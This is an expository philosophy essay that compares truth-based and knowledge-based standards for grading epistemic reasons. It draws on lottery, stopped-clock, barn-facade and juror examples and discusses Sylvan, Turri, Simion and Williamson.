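# Grading reasons for belief by the knowledge they tend to produce, and the veridical hallucination objection

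## What is a reason for belief?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the standards for good belief. Part of it concerns reasons, both what counts in favour of believing something and what people actually go on when they believe it. Philosophers disagree about what makes some reasons better than others. One proposal ranks reasons by how strongly beliefs based on them tend to be knowledge. Critics object with the case of a person who hallucinates a scene that happens to match what is really in front of her. A simple example can illustrate most of the terms needed to follow this debate. Ruth walks into a kitchen in daylight, sees a red cup on the table, and believes that there is a red cup on the table.

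### Kinds of reason

Perhaps Ruth looked at the table because a friend mentioned coffee. If asked for her reason for believing that a cup is there, she would say that she saw it. She would not offer the friend's remark as her reason, because it helps explain how she came to have the belief but doesn't suggest that a cup is there.

Philosophers first drew the distinctions needed here for action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out. A normative reason is a consideration that "counts in favour of" doing something, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase. A motivating reason is one for which a person actually does it. Other facts merely explain what a person does, as the remark about coffee explains Ruth's glance. A consideration can be both normative and motivating. For example, a finance minister might introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child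 obesity, which may also be a good reason to introduce it. If she introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, her motivating reason is not a normative reason for a minister.

The same holds for belief. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Kurt Sylvan describes Bobby, who thinks he will meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. That is Bobby's reason, though a bad one. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains her beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them.

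An epistemic reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing something by bearing on whether it is true or known. If someone offers Ruth a hundred pounds to believe that a cup is there, the money may make the belief worth having, but it has no bearing on whether the cup is there. Evidence is the standard example, but it may not be the only one, as Sylvan points out in *Epistemic Reasons I*, borrowing an argument from Clayton Littlejohn. If Ruth had caught only a glimpse in the dark, the thinness of her evidence would have been a reason to suspend judgement, but not further evidence for or against the cup's being there. Some philosophers now deny that epistemic reasons are normative, but Kiesewetter (2022), in *Are epistemic reasons normative?*, defends the older view that they are.

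### Reasons that exist and reasons one possesses

A normative reason can exist even if the person it concerns is unaware of it. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams thought it natural to say that this man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he has. If he does drink it, he still acts rationally relative to his false belief. In Sylvan's later version, the petrol in the glass gives the drinker, Bernie, a conclusive reason not to drink it, but he does not possess that reason because the drink looks ordinary.

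A person possesses a reason when it is available for her to base a belief on. Suppose that a photograph of the cup on the kitchen table, taken a minute ago, lies in a drawer that Ruth has never opened. It is natural to say that the photograph gives a reason to believe that the cup is there, and that Ruth does not have this reason. John Turri, in *The Ontology of Epistemic Reasons*, allows for such cases. He says there might be reasons, which none of us has, to expect an influenza pandemic. Sylvan, in *Respect for Truth and the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality*, is more cautious about extending the point from action to belief. If a person has no way of finding out about some fact, he doubts that the fact is a reason *for her* to believe what follows from it. On either view, she cannot base a belief on it.

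Sylvan finds two conditions for possessing a reason. First, a person needs access to the fact, as Ruth has by seeing the cup. Second, she needs some sensitivity to what the fact supports. If the fact entails a conclusion through a deduction she could never follow, she has the fact but does not have it as a reason for that conclusion. This sensitivity need not involve thoughts about reasons. A person can follow a good pattern of inference without having the concept of a reason, much as a speaker can follow a rule of grammar that she could not state.

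Access is the contentious condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification*, some philosophers hold that a person possesses a fact only if she is in a position to know it. What possession requires matters to "reasons-first" epistemologists, who hold that reasons explain justification, rationality and the other normative standings in the field, and so cannot explain possession in terms of justified belief without circularity. Sylvan and Sosa, in *The place of reasons in epistemology* (2018), reject the reasons-first view partly because reasons can justify a belief only once someone possesses them, and they take competence to be the more basic notion.

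### What sort of thing a reason is

So far, the word "reason" has covered three different sorts of thing: Ruth's seeing the cup, the cup's being there, and what she believes about it. Turri distinguishes three views of what reasons are. Statists take them to be mental states or events, factualists take them to be facts in the world outside the mind, and abstractionists take them to be propositions, the contents of mental states, which may be true or false. The choice between these views looks like more than a matter of wording when Ruth's experience misleads her, though it may not while she sees the cup. Philosophers call it the "good case" when a person perceives something, and the "bad case" when she has an illusion or hallucination that she cannot tell apart from perceiving it.

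| View | Ruth's reason when she sees the cup | Her reason when she hallucinates a cup on an empty table |
|---|---|---|
| Statism | Her visual experience | Her visual experience |
| Factualism | The fact that a red cup is there | Some other fact, or none |
| Abstractionism | The proposition that a red cup is there | The same proposition, now false |

Turri, a statist, emphasizes the right-hand column. Suppose an evil genius gives Ruth's twin experiences that the twin could not tell from Ruth's. Intuitively, both women believe for the same reason that a cup is there. A factualist seems unable to agree, because only Ruth has a cup in front of her. The factualist might appeal to a fact that the twins share, that it *looks* to each of them as if a cup is there. Turri thinks that this abandons the view, whose attraction was that reasons can be facts about the world beyond the mind.

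He also objects that abstractionism seems to make perceptual belief circular, when there is nothing circular about trusting one's eyes. Ruth's reason for believing that a red cup is there would be the proposition that a red cup is there. Sylvan has a good reply, which factualists can also use. When a person in pain believes that she is in pain, her reason is plausibly the fact that she is. She responds to that fact directly, without inference, so she does not reason in a circle. Perception may work in the same way.

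Other considerations favour the view that reasons are facts or propositions. When Ruth wonders whether a cup is there, she attends to the table, not to her own mind. Some uses of evidence also seem to require propositions, such as ruling out a hypothesis that is inconsistent with the evidence. Experience still matters on this approach because it puts Ruth in possession of her reason. Sylvan quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that "to provide something is not to consist of it," which here means that experience can provide a reason without being the reason.

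Jonathan Dancy raises a more general objection to statism. He argues that good reasons are mostly facts about our surroundings, so if our reasons were mental states, we could hardly ever act or believe for a good reason. Turri answers that what makes a reason good need not be part of the reason, which matters for how reasons are graded. Suppose Ruth's experience is a good reason because experiences like it reliably indicate cups. That reliability depends on the light, how the cup's surface reflects it, and how her visual system works, most of which lies outside her mind. A statist can therefore hold that two experiences are exactly alike from the inside but differ in quality as reasons. A factualist can also say that the perceiver has a reason that the hallucinator lacks.

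### Having a reason and believing for it

A person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors at the trial of Mr Mansour, who is guilty. Miss Knowit and Miss Not have both paid close attention, and both have good reason to believe that he is guilty. Miss Knowit bases her belief on the evidence and knows that he is guilty. Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious, and she does not know it.

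Both jurors have justification for the belief, which philosophers call propositional justification, but only Miss Knowit holds the belief in a justified way, which they call doxastic justification. The jurors differ in basing, the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person actually holds it. Ruth would be in Miss Not's position if she saw the cup clearly but believed it was there only because a horoscope had promised her one. A person has a good ground when she possesses a basis for her belief and that basis really supports it. Philosophers disagree about what "really supports" requires, and much of the argument over hallucination depends on the answer.

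On most accounts, a belief is based on a reason when the reason, or the mental state that represents it, causally sustains the belief. But not every way of causally sustaining a belief counts as basing. In an example that Sylvan adapts from Turri, a neural malfunction makes Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Nobody would call the lettuce his reason for the second belief. Turri therefore requires that the causing manifest a cognitive trait, such as the habit of taking experience at face value. Ruth's belief meets this requirement.

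A few philosophers have doubted that a reason must cause a belief for the belief to be based on it. Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who believes, because of fortune-telling cards, that his client is innocent of a murder, and who then finds decisive evidence of the client's innocence. Only the cards sustain his belief, but Lehrer maintained that the lawyer still knows on the basis of the evidence. Many readers have found this unconvincing, since it is hard to see how the lawyer could know because of evidence that makes no difference to what he believes.

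Proper causes and good evidence are not enough to justify a belief, as a second pair of jurors shows. Turri's Miss Proper and Miss Improper both know that Mansour had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both infer his guilt from these facts. Miss Proper sees that the facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely, whereas Miss Improper accepts that they do because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief rests on excellent reasons, but she is not justified in holding it, because the way a person uses a reason also matters. Anyone who wants to grade the trial evidence by how beliefs based on it turn out will have to decide whether to count Miss Improper's belief.

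### Justified true belief without knowledge

A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose that Ruth looks at the kitchen clock, which has always kept good time. It reads 4:30, so she believes that it is 4:30, and she is right. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet she does not know what time it is, because she is right only by luck.

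The clock example comes from Bertrand Russell, who used it in 1948 to show that a true belief can fall short of knowledge. He made the same point in *My Philosophical Development*. OpenStax's *Knowledge* adds that the clock is known for its reliability, which makes the belief justified. Such cases are now called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 used similar ones to argue against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Cambridge University Press's *Knowing what knowing is* (2018) presents Russell's clock as a forerunner.

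Philosophers have since proposed many extra conditions to repair the definition, but none has won general acceptance. "Knowledge-first" epistemologists respond by explaining justified belief in terms of knowledge, rather than the other way round.

### What makes one reason better than another?

Suppose Ruth has two reasons to think there is a red cup on the table. She can see one there, in daylight, from a metre away. Her flatmate, who is often wrong about such things, also told her an hour ago that he had left one out. Seeing the cup is the better reason, and there are at least three accounts of why.

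One account grades reasons by evidential support. On Patrick Bondy's definition, which appears in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an evidential reason for believing something is one that indicates it is true. This suggests that a better reason indicates it more strongly. A second account grades types of reason by how often the beliefs based on them tend to be true. On this account, a clear view in daylight is a better reason than a careless flatmate's word because beliefs based on it are true more often. The third account grades types of reason by how far the beliefs based on them tend to be knowledge.

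All three favour seeing the cup over taking the flatmate's word, and they usually agree in ordinary cases, but they can disagree. When the evil genius deceives someone, their experience of a red cup still seems to support the belief that a cup is there, although such experiences no longer tend to produce true beliefs. Ruth's belief about the time meets the standard of truth but not that of knowledge.

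## How would reasons be graded by the knowledge they tend to produce?

Ruth's two reasons for thinking that a red cup is on the table differ in strength, and a theory of reasons should explain how. Sylvan uses the phrase "criterion of quality" for a principle that determines when an epistemic reason is good, or better than another. He suggests that one natural way to find such a principle is to start from the goals of believing, such as gaining truth and avoiding error. A reason for believing something is then good to the extent that believing it for that reason objectively raises one's chance of reaching those goals on the matter. The word "objectively" excludes reasons that only seem to lead to the truth.

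Sylvan compares this approach to rule consequentialism in ethics, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results. His slogan for the version about belief is "What if we always reasoned like that?" On one form of the view, a reason is good enough for belief only if a policy of believing similar claims on similar grounds in similar cases leads to a high ratio of true to false beliefs.

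Sylvan states the criterion in terms of truth, but he notes that some philosophers count knowledge among the basic goals. Replacing true belief with knowledge gives the knowledge standard, on which a reason is better the more strongly beliefs based on reasons of its type tend to be knowledge. Sylvan doesn't defend this standard, and he ends up rejecting all goal-based criteria. He thinks we should respect truth rather than try to produce as many true beliefs as possible. Drawing on Selim Berker, he points out that even if believing an obvious falsehood today would save you from believing many falsehoods next year, that gives you no epistemic reason to believe it. A defender of the knowledge standard can agree if she counts only the beliefs based on a given type of reason and ignores the further effects of holding them.

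### Two measures

Let R be a type of reason and C a set of conditions, and consider everyone who believes something on a reason of type R in those conditions. Two probabilities describe how their beliefs turn out:

t(R) = the probability that p is true, given that someone in C believes p on a reason of type R

k(R) = the probability that the person knows p, given that she is in C and believes p on a reason of type R

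One type of reason is better than another on the truth standard if its t is higher, and on the knowledge standard if its k is higher.

Nobody can know something false, so every belief that counts towards k(R) also counts towards t(R), and so k(R) can never exceed t(R). The difference, t(R) − k(R), is the probability that the belief is true but is not knowledge. Ruth's belief about the time, based on the stopped clock, is one such belief.

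We can also write k(R) as a product, k(R) = t(R) × q(R), where q(R) is the share of the true beliefs based on R that are knowledge. If q were the same for every type of reason, the two standards would always put reasons in the same order. They disagree when a less accurate type of reason has a high enough q to make up for its lower t. When both types are accurate, a small difference in q is enough. If one type has a t of 0.99 and another a t of 0.95, the second does better on the knowledge standard if its q is more than about 4 per cent higher than the first's.

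### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

The standard example of such a disagreement is a lottery. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket, exactly one ticket wins, and the draw has taken place but nobody has heard the result. Each person believes "my ticket lost" because of the odds. Of these beliefs, 999,999 are true and one is false, so t is 0.999999. Yet it seems that none of them knows their ticket lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common view that a person can know this from a newspaper report but not from statistical evidence alone. On that view, k is 0.

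Newspapers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that when people believe a newspaper's report of a match result, their belief is true 99.9 per cent of the time and is knowledge 99 per cent of the time. In the other 0.9 per cent of cases, the belief is true only by luck. A paper might print last week's score under this week's date when the team happened to win by the same score both weeks.

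| Out of a million beliefs based on | Knowledge | True but not knowledge | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds in the lottery | 0 | 999,999 | 1 |
| A newspaper's report of a result | 990,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

On the truth standard, the odds are the better reason, since they lead to error a thousand times less often. On the knowledge standard, the newspaper is better, scoring 0.99 to the odds' 0. This reversal depends on holding that the ticket-holders don't know they lost. Someone who thinks the 999,999 losers do know this will set k for the odds at 0.999999, which makes the odds the better reason on both standards.

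A grade of zero may seem too harsh for the odds. Suppose a ticket-holder believes that her ticket lost because her horoscope predicted a disappointment. Her k is also 0, so the knowledge standard gives the odds and the horoscope the same grade, although the odds are obviously the better guide. The truth standard does no better, because almost every ticket loses and so almost everyone who trusts such a horoscope will be right. Both standards measure how often beliefs succeed, not how much the reason contributed to their success. A defender of the knowledge standard can add that it grades reasons for outright belief, so the odds may still justify being almost certain that the ticket lost, while the horoscope does not.

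Dutant and Littlejohn (2023), in *What is rational belief?*, draw this distinction between confidence and belief. In a case they discuss, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard and all but one attack a guard. We know only that the defendant was in the yard. Dutant and Littlejohn hold that we may be nearly certain of his guilt but shouldn't believe outright that he is guilty. If the evidence had come from an eyewitness instead, belief might be reasonable even though we ought to be less confident. Suppose that such witnesses are right 95 per cent of the time and give us knowledge 90 per cent of the time. Then the statistical evidence scores higher than the testimony on the truth standard, by 0.99 to 0.95, but lower on the knowledge standard, by 0 to 0.9.

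Dutant and Littlejohn's explanation comes close to the knowledge standard. Many philosophers find it natural that if it is rational to believe one thing, it is rational to believe anything more probable on one's evidence. The prisoners are a counterexample if it is rational to believe the eyewitness but not the statistics. Dutant and Littlejohn trace the mistake to the assumption that a belief is good, from the standpoint of inquiry, whenever it is true. They hold instead that a belief is good in this way only if it is knowledge, a view they call "Gnosticism". They can still say that we should compare beliefs by how likely they are to be good, because the belief about the prisoner based on statistics has no chance of being knowledge.

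Dutant and Littlejohn, however, ask when it is rational to believe something, not which of two reasons is better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one answer they have given is that believing something is rational if it is sufficiently probable that one is in a position to know it. That probability concerns one person and one proposition, whereas k(R) describes a class of beliefs. The knowledge standard is therefore a reconstruction, which takes its form from the criterion Sylvan sets up for truth and its goal from philosophers such as Dutant and Littlejohn, who do not themselves use k(R) to rank reasons.

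### How widely to draw the type

The definition of k(R) yields no number until someone says what type a reason belongs to, and the same reason can get very different grades under different types. When Ruth read the kitchen clock, she was reading a clock that had always kept good time. Beliefs based on such clocks are mostly knowledge, so under that description her reason gets a high grade. But she was also reading a stopped clock, which is right to the minute for only two of the 1,440 minutes in a day. For glances at stopped clocks at random moments, t is about 0.0014 and k is 0.

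Philosophers call this the generality problem and have long raised it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. Grading reasons by knowledge instead of truth doesn't remove the problem.

Even the lottery result depends on how we define the type of reason. The figure of 0.999 was for newspaper reports of results in general. A narrower type includes only people who compare their ticket with the winning number in the paper and conclude that they lost. If the paper misprints the number once in a thousand draws, almost all of these readers are still right, because almost every ticket loses whatever the paper prints. A reader is wrong only if the paper misprinted the number and hers was the real winner, which happens about once in a billion times. For this type, t is higher than it is for the odds, so the newspaper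 is the better reason by both standards. The standards still differ on how much better it is, since k is about 0.999 for these readers and 0 for people who rely on the odds. The eyewitness is a safer example of a reversal, as long as we compare the statistics about the yard with a witness in some other case, where no such statistics already point to guilt.

If the type is too broad, such as "visual experience", Ruth's clear view of the cup gets the same grade as a shape glimpsed through fog. If the type is so narrow that it includes only Ruth's look at this cup at this moment, there is just one belief to count, and k is 1 if she knows and 0 if she doesn't. Nobody could then have a good reason but fail to know through bad luck, a possibility most philosophers want to allow.

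The type must also take account of what the person believes. Sylvan discusses the old example of the speckled hen. Someone looks at a hen with 77 speckles on the side facing her, and her experience may represent all 77. The experience gives her a good reason to believe that the hen has many speckles, but not that it has at least 77, because she cannot tell such numbers at a glance. So we have to grade the experience as a reason for beliefs of a certain kind, rather than on its own.

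A harder question is whether a reason's history helps to fix its type. Sylvan borrows a case from John Greco in which Maria clearly seems to remember that Dean Martin is Italian. She got this belief from someone she knew to be wildly untrustworthy, but she has forgotten where it came from. If the type is "clear apparent memory", she has a good reason, because most such memories preserve knowledge. If the type is "apparent memory that began with a source one knew to be unreliable", she has a bad one. Maria can't tell which description fits her. Sylvan finds it intuitive that her reason is bad because of its origin, although she would be irrational not to believe what she seems to remember. Richard Feldman, replying to Greco, argued that her belief is justified because she is rational to hold it. The dispute matters for hallucination because a person who hallucinates also can't tell how her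 experience came about.

One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to base it on the believer's abilities. Christoph Kelp, for example, explains competent belief by an ability to know propositions within a certain range and in certain conditions. Ruth can recognize ordinary objects at close quarters in good light. That ability covers the cup but not shapes in fog or the exact number of speckles on a hen. This approach is reasonable, and it fits Turri's view that basing a belief on a reason manifests a cognitive trait. But abilities can be wide or narrow too, so appealing to them rules out the silly types without always leaving exactly one. Ruth can recognize cups, crockery and household objects, and she may be better at some than at others.

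The grade also depends on whose beliefs count. Miss Improper is the juror who trusts the evidence of Mansour's guilt only because of a tea-leaf reading. If beliefs like hers count, the evidence gets a lower grade whenever many jurors are foolish, even though the evidence itself seems no worse. It is probably more sensible to exclude such beliefs and treat the competent use of a reason as part of the type. But the standard then needs an account of competent use, which k(R) cannot supply.

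### Which conditions count

Conditions make as much difference as types. In Alvin Goldman's well-known example, Henry drives through a district full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. If there are 99 façades for every real barn, t is 0.01 for beliefs based on how things look from the road in that district. Most philosophers would put k at 0, because they think that even Henry's true belief is too lucky to be knowledge. Across the whole country, where façades are rare, both figures are close to 1. Whether Henry has a good reason therefore depends on whether we count beliefs in the district or in the country.

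One option is to grade a reason by the knowledge it tends to produce in the believer's own circumstances. Sylvan supports this with an example in which the *National Inquirer* is as reliable in some distant possible world as the *New York Times* is in ours. Its reports would be good reasons for the people who lived there, and it would be strange to grade those reasons lower because of what the paper prints in our world. But this approach also makes the experiences of the evil genius's victim bad reasons, however sensible she is, which is an unwelcome result. When Sylvan sets out the goal-based view, he accepts this result on its behalf, saying that she believes rationally and has an excuse but that her reasons are still bad.

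Another option is to use the same conditions for every case, such as those in which our faculties normally work. The evil genius's victim might then have good reasons despite her surroundings. This option requires an account of what "normal" means, as do several defences of the hallucinator's reasons.

### What a tendency is

The knowledge standard also depends on what beliefs "tend" to be, a word with a history in reliabilism. Goldman described reliability as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false" (quoted in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, 2025). A tendency could depend on what has happened, what would happen, or what something is for.

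If a tendency is a frequency, k(R) is the share of actual beliefs based on R that are knowledge. This is the simplest interpretation, and the numbers in the table fit it, but it works badly for reasons that people rarely use. Suppose an astronomer builds a new kind of instrument, takes one reading from it, and loses it in a fire. The frequency is 1 if that reading gave her knowledge and 0 if a speck of dust spoiled it. Neither figure seems to reflect how good a reason the reading was, and if she had never switched the instrument on, there would be no frequency.

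Treating the tendency as a disposition avoids this difficulty. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Likewise, readings from the instrument may be disposed to give knowledge, whatever happened on the one occasion. A disposition can also remain when circumstances prevent it from showing. A vase is still fragile in a room full of pillows, though it may not be if someone has filled its pores with glue. For a reason, it can be hard to say whether circumstances have removed the disposition or only kept it from showing, so the question about conditions returns. The barn façades may only prevent Henry's experience from giving him knowledge, as the pillows protect the vase, or experiences of barns may have no tendency to give knowledge in that district.

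Functions differ from both. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive and so explains why we have hearts. A thing can have a function that it seldom fulfils. The function of sperm cells is to fertilize eggs, but almost none of them do. If experience has the function of giving us knowledge, it keeps that function even where it often fails. But functions alone don't give a ranking, so anyone who wants to rank reasons in this way would still have to say how well each type performs its function, and in what circumstances.

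The dispositional reading seems to fit k(R) best. It yields degrees, it covers reasons that people rarely use, and observed frequencies are still good evidence of k(R)'s value. Its weakness is that nobody can calculate k(R) without first settling the type and the conditions. Examples like the lottery can give precise figures only because they stipulate so much.

### Reasons as indicators of knowledge

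The philosopher Mona Simion also explains reasons in terms of knowledge, but without counting successes. On her view, a reason for doing something is a fact that indicates that doing it would be good by some kind of norm. If you hear that a band you like is playing tonight, that is a reason to go to the concert because it indicates that going would be good for you. She holds that a good belief is one that is knowledge, so an epistemic reason for a belief is a "knowledge indicator", and a reason against it is an indicator of ignorance.

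The account then depends on what "indicates" means. Simion rejects the obvious suggestion that a fact indicates knowledge if it makes it more probable that the person knows. She uses a case adapted from Jonathan Ichikawa. Your grandfather feels ill, and you look for a thermometer to find out whether he has a fever. Finding the thermometer makes it more probable that you will come to know that he has a fever, but it is no reason to believe that he has one. Failing to find it lowers your chances of knowing, but doesn't weaken any reason you already had for believing that he has a fever, such as his hot forehead.

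Suppose your evidence makes it 50 per cent probable that he has a fever, and you can't know whether he does without the thermometer. Once you find it, you have a 50 per cent chance of soon knowing that he has a fever and a 50 per cent chance of soon knowing that he doesn't. On the obvious suggestion, finding the thermometer would be a reason to believe both that he has a fever and that he doesn't.

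Simion's second objection is that if reasons against a belief consist of evidence that one doesn't know, a person has to be able to think about knowledge to have them. Small children can have reasons to give up a belief, but they may not be able to think about knowledge.

She turns instead to evidential probability, the probability of something given all the evidence a person has. A fact supports p for you if it raises the probability of p on your evidence. Finding the thermometer leaves the probability of a fever at 50 per cent, so it isn't a reason to believe either way. A reading of 39 degrees raises that probability, so it is a reason to believe there is a fever. Simion says that, in normal conditions, facts that raise the evidential probability of p bring you closer to knowing p.

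Simion also defines evidence in terms of knowledge. She says that you have a fact as evidence if you are in a position to know it, even if you don't actually know it. She imagines a detective, Dave, who finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the weapon and a letter confessing. Dave is a friend of the butler and can't bring himself to believe any of it. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows, so on his view Dave has no evidence against the butler. Simion finds that implausible. On her view Dave does have evidence, because he is in a position to know these facts.

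The thermometer case doesn't refute the knowledge standard, because k(R) is the probability that you know something if you believe it *on the basis of* R, not the probability that you will know it once R is present. Anyone who believed that her grandfather had a fever on the basis of having found a thermometer would not know it, so k is 0 when R is the finding of the thermometer. Both approaches therefore give the right verdict in this case.

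Suppose there is nearly always a table in front of me when I wish for one, but nobody has noticed this correlation. A frequency measure of truth gives the wish a high grade as a reason to believe that a table is there. Simion denies that it is a reason at all, because it doesn't raise the probability of a table on my evidence. The knowledge standard is compatible with her view only if beliefs based on such wishes are not knowledge, however reliably true they are, which is a further claim about what knowledge requires.

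Evidential probability also changes with what else a person has learned. In another of Simion's examples, your neighbour George tells you something, and his word makes you 80 per cent confident of it. You might raise your confidence to 90 per cent if Mary tells you that George is the leading expert on the subject, or lower it to 40 per cent if she tells you that he is a known liar about it. George's word has different weight for you in each case. A defender of k(R) could get this result only by treating these as different types of reason, such as "testimony from someone whom others call an expert", whereas Simion's account gives it without any new decision about types.

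Simion's account is less useful, however, for ranking reasons by the knowledge they produce. Her condition determines only whether a fact is a reason. The natural way to extend it is to rank reasons by how much they raise the probability of the belief, which is again grading them by evidential support. By that measure, the lottery odds are very good evidence that a ticket lost. Simion denies that a ticket-holder may believe the ticket lost on the odds alone, but she bases this on her theory of justified belief, which requires the belief to come from a capacity whose function is to produce knowledge.

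## Why use knowledge as the standard, and not truth?

Ruth's belief about the time counts as a success on the truth standard but not on the knowledge standard. A defender of the knowledge standard has to explain why true beliefs like this one shouldn't count. Some philosophers argue that beliefs ought to be knowledge, and others argue that the purpose of believing is to produce knowledge. Their arguments are mostly about when a belief is justified, not how to rank reasons, so it isn't obvious how far they help here.

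### Ought beliefs to be knowledge?

Williamson (2014) argues in *Knowledge First* that if justification is the basic standard for belief, and beliefs ought to be knowledge, then we should explain justification through knowledge. The second premise, that we should believe something only if we know it, is called the knowledge norm of belief.

Williamson concludes from this that a belief is fully justified only when it is knowledge. If scientists feed a brain in a vat experiences like those of ordinary life, it will believe that it has hands. Williamson denies that this belief is justified, but he thinks the brain has a good excuse, since for all the brain knows, it knows that it has hands.

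Many philosophers find this too strict, because it rules out justified false beliefs. Simion adds that excuses don't distinguish some better beliefs from worse ones. Suppose I believe my train leaves at eight because the rail company's website says so, and the website is wrong. Someone else believes the same thing out of wishful thinking and has never had a chance to learn that wishful thinking is unreliable. Neither of us knows, and perhaps neither of us is to blame, but I seem to be doing better. She also points out that we usually distinguish acting well from succeeding. For example, a gift to charity can be justified even if, by bad luck, the money never arrives.

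The knowledge standard avoids these problems because it grades types of reason. Rail websites usually give people knowledge of train times, so the website was a good reason even on the day it was wrong, and wishful thinking was a bad one. We can therefore accept Williamson's premises, and explain justification through knowledge, without saying that only knowledge is justified. (Williamson himself grades beliefs that fall short of knowledge in another way, by how probable they are given what the person knows.)

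The premises are harder to defend against someone who prefers truth. She can argue in the same way that if beliefs ought to be true, we should explain justification through truth. So the argument supports knowledge over truth only if we already have some reason to accept the knowledge norm.

Williamson thinks that believing is related to knowing as trying is related to doing. If someone schemes to get rich and becomes rich only through an unintended chain of events, her scheme still failed. In the same way, a belief that is true by luck has not succeeded as a belief. This is a natural way to think about Ruth and the clock, but the comparison can also be used to defend truth as the standard. The schemer wanted to be rich, and now she is. One might reply that Ruth wanted to know what time it was, but if she only wanted to catch her bus, having the right time was enough.

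### "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do"

Another argument for the knowledge norm starts from a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. It sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." Yet the statement could easily be true, since dogs bark whether or not I know it. It also seems absurd to believe it without saying it.

The knowledge norm explains why. If I knew the whole statement, I would know each half of it, so I would know that dogs bark. But I could know the second half only if it were true, and then I would not know that dogs bark. That is a contradiction, so nobody can know a statement of this form about herself. If we should believe only what we know, we should never believe such a statement.

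The truth standard doesn't give this result, because these statements can be true. If the ticket-holders in the lottery don't know that they lost, and one of them believes "my ticket lost, but I don't know that it did" because of the odds, t is 0.999999, so the truth standard makes the odds an excellent reason for this strange belief. On the knowledge standard, k is 0 for the odds and for any other reason she might have.

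Someone who defends truth as the standard might try to explain the absurdity through how conversation works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Matthew Weiner argues that we should assert only what is true, and that Paul Grice's general principles of conversation explain why Moore's sentences sound wrong. This explanation works less well for belief, because if I privately believe that dogs bark and that I don't know it, I have no audience to mislead.

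But it is less clear that anything is wrong with the belief. Ruth might believe that her flatmate is at home and, when pressed, admit that she doesn't know. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in this, because they think it takes less evidence to believe something reasonably than to know it. A defender of the knowledge norm can answer that Ruth only thinks it *likely* that he is at home, and that outright belief is a firmer state. That reply fits Dutant and Littlejohn's distinction between belief and confidence, but the norm then applies to fewer beliefs.

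The argument may also support too many standards. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds odd to many people too, and Jason Stanley has used such sentences to argue that we should assert only what we are certain of. If the oddness of a sentence is evidence of what beliefs ought to be, perhaps we should rank reasons by how often they lead to certainty. Turri has pointed out that "Is it raining?" and "Do you know whether it's raining?" are usually interchangeable questions, whereas "Are you certain that it's raining?" is a strange way to begin. That is some evidence that we ordinarily expect knowledge of one another, though it is again evidence about assertion.

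I find Moore's puzzle the best reason to think that knowledge matters to firm belief in a way that truth alone does not. But the puzzle supports a rule about what to believe, and such a rule doesn't tell us how to compare two reasons when neither guarantees knowledge.

### What is belief formation for?

Simion tries to derive the knowledge norm from a more basic claim, that the function of inquiry is to produce knowledge. She uses "inquiry" broadly, to include forming beliefs automatically, as Ruth does when she sees the cup.

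One of Simion's arguments is that practices tend to aim at the most valuable thing they can achieve. The goal of driving, for example, is to get us to our destination in a reasonable time, not to teleport us there, which is impossible, or to leave us an inch short, which is easier but less valuable. She thinks knowledge is more valuable than true belief without knowledge, and usually easy to get. We only have to open our eyes or listen to what people tell us. Certainty and understanding are much harder to get.

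Simion accepts that true belief is at least as easy to achieve as knowledge, since every case of knowledge involves a true belief. The argument therefore depends on knowledge being more valuable than true belief, which someone who defends truth as the standard is likely to question.

An appeal to our history doesn't settle the matter either. The heart's function is to pump blood round the body, not just to pump, because only pumping blood helped our ancestors. But a true belief about where the lion was would have helped them whether or not it was knowledge. Simion also thinks that in ordinary life true beliefs are nearly always knowledge. If so, nearly all past successes at producing true beliefs were also successes at producing knowledge. She can reply that she means *epistemic* functions, which come from epistemic benefits and not from survival. That takes us back to whether knowledge is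 epistemically more valuable than true belief.

Her other argument begins with representation:

1. Our belief-forming systems represent the world, and their function is to do so successfully.
2. They represent the world successfully only when they produce knowledge.
3. A thing with a function ought to work in a way that tends to fulfil that function in normal conditions.
4. A belief is justified if and only if the system that formed it worked as it ought to.

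It follows that a belief is justified if and only if it was formed in a way that tends, in normal conditions, to produce knowledge. This is close to the knowledge standard, and it settles which conditions count. It also allows for justified false beliefs. A belief can be properly formed and still be false, just as a heart can work properly and still fail to pump blood if a surgeon has connected it to a supply of orange juice.

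Most of the disagreement will be about the second premise. Surely a belief represents the world successfully if it is true?

#### The dancer

Simion answers with a variation on a case of Hilary Putnam's, in which an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. The ant has never heard of Churchill, and most people agree that it hasn't drawn a picture of him. In Simion's version, Mary, who knows Churchill well, is dancing salsa on a beach when her feet happen to trace a recognizable caricature of him in the sand. Unlike the ant, Mary can think about Churchill, but she hasn't drawn him either, because the line looks like him only by luck. Simion concludes that representation, like knowledge, is incompatible with this sort of luck, so a system that produces beliefs that are true only by luck doesn't represent the world successfully.

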